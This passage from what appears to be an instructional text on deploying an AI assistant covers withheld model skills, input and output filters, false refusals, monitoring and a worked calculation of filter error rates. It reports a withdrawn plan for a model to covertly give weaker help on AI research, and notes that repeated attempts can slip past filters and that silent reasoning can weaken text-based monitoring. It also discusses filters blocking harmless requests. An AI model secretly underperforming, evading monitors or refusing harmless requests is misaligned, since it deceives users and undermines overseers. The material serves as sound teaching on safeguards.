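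Both approaches had weaknesses. A propagandist could ignore the code of conduct and never send an email. By September, anyone who wanted a model as large as the full GPT-2 could download CTRL, which was also easier to steer, so OpenAI's last two months of delay probably achieved little. Neither company could take a model back once people had downloaded its weights.

Companies that keep the weights on their own computers have more choices. In November 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model as both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organisations that work in those fields can apply to use Mythos. *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* (Breunig, 2026) quotes the launch post on a further limit. During training, Anthropic held back some skills that could speed up AI development, such as improving model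 architectures, so both versions perform about as well as the older Opus 5.5 on those tasks. Holding back a skill during training means that users can't recover it by getting around a filter.

The provider should run the assistant on its own servers and not publish the weights, since anyone with the weights could remove the system prompt and the filters. It could start with a few hundred customers, read many of their conversations, and open the assistant to more people if the error rates match those from testing.

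### Filters, refusals and monitoring

An input filter is a classifier that checks a request before the model answers. It can block an obvious request for a scam letter, which saves the computation needed to generate a reply. An output filter checks the reply before the customer receives it, so it can also catch a harmful reply to an innocent-looking question. Both filters work separately from the assistant, so a message that gets the assistant to ignore its rules won't necessarily get past them.

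Filters also block harmless text, which can itself do harm. If a customer asks whether an emergency alarm will work during planned maintenance, a filter for medical advice might block the answer. Someone who asks how to "kill" a frozen program might get a warning about violence. A filter may also repeat the pattern from 2021 and block customers more often because of their dialect or because they mention being gay. A developer who counts only the violations that get through will always prefer a stricter filter.

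A blocked customer should at least know what happened and have a way to reach a person. Breunig describes how hiding safeguards can damage trust in a company. Anthropic planned to have Claude Fable 5 give less effective help with some AI research without telling the user, through altered prompts, steering vectors or small changes to the weights. It withdrew the plan after researchers criticized it. Breunig argues that the episode left many AI developers with little trust in Anthropic, and some now suspect sabotage when Claude makes a mistake.

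Monitoring helps catch problems that the filters miss. The provider should have people read a random sample of unflagged conversations, because the flagged ones contain no evidence about misses. It should also compare results across groups of customers. Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (2026) analyses 300,000 real conversations to see how the values Claude expresses vary by model and language. The provider could do the same on a small scale by comparing tone and refusal rates for each language it supports.

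Monitoring a model by reading its text may become less effective as models improve. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic is therefore developing monitors that examine a model's internal activations. For a broadband assistant, monitoring its replies and action log is probably enough.

### Violations per million requests

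Suppose the assistant answers a million requests, and 1,000 of its replies would break the provider's rules. The provider adds an output filter that catches 95% of these and wrongly blocks 0.5% of harmless replies. A stricter setting would catch 99% but wrongly block 3% (all these rates are invented).

| Set-up | Violations that reach a customer | Harmless replies blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 1,000 | 0 |
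| Standard filter | 1,000 × 0.05 = 50 | 999,000 × 0.005 = 4,995 |
| Strict filter | 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 | 999,000 × 0.03 = 29,970 |

The standard filter blocks 950 violations, but 84% of the replies it blocks are harmless, because harmless replies are so much more common. It blocks about five harmless replies for each violation. The strict setting blocks 40 more violations and 24,975 more harmless replies, or about 624 for each additional violation. That would be far too many if the violations were rude remarks, but it might be acceptable if they could lead to someone's death.

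The false refusals may also be unevenly spread among customers. If 50,000 of the harmless replies go to customers who write in a particular dialect, and the standard filter blocks 2% of those replies, that group gets 1,000 false refusals. About 5% of the customers would then get a fifth of all the false refusals.

Adding an input filter that stops 80% of the requests behind these violations would reduce the remaining 50 to 10 if the two filters made unrelated mistakes, but would remove none if they missed the same cases. A determined user can also keep trying. If each attempt produces a forbidden reply that has an independent 5% chance of passing the standard filter, at least one of 20 attempts will pass with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Suspending an account after several blocked replies would therefore do more to stop such a user than a slightly better filter.

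The estimate is only as accurate as the error rates used to calculate it. If the provider measured the 95% by testing the filter on 100 forbidden replies, the true figure could plausibly be from 89% to 98%, and from about 20 to 110 violations could get through.
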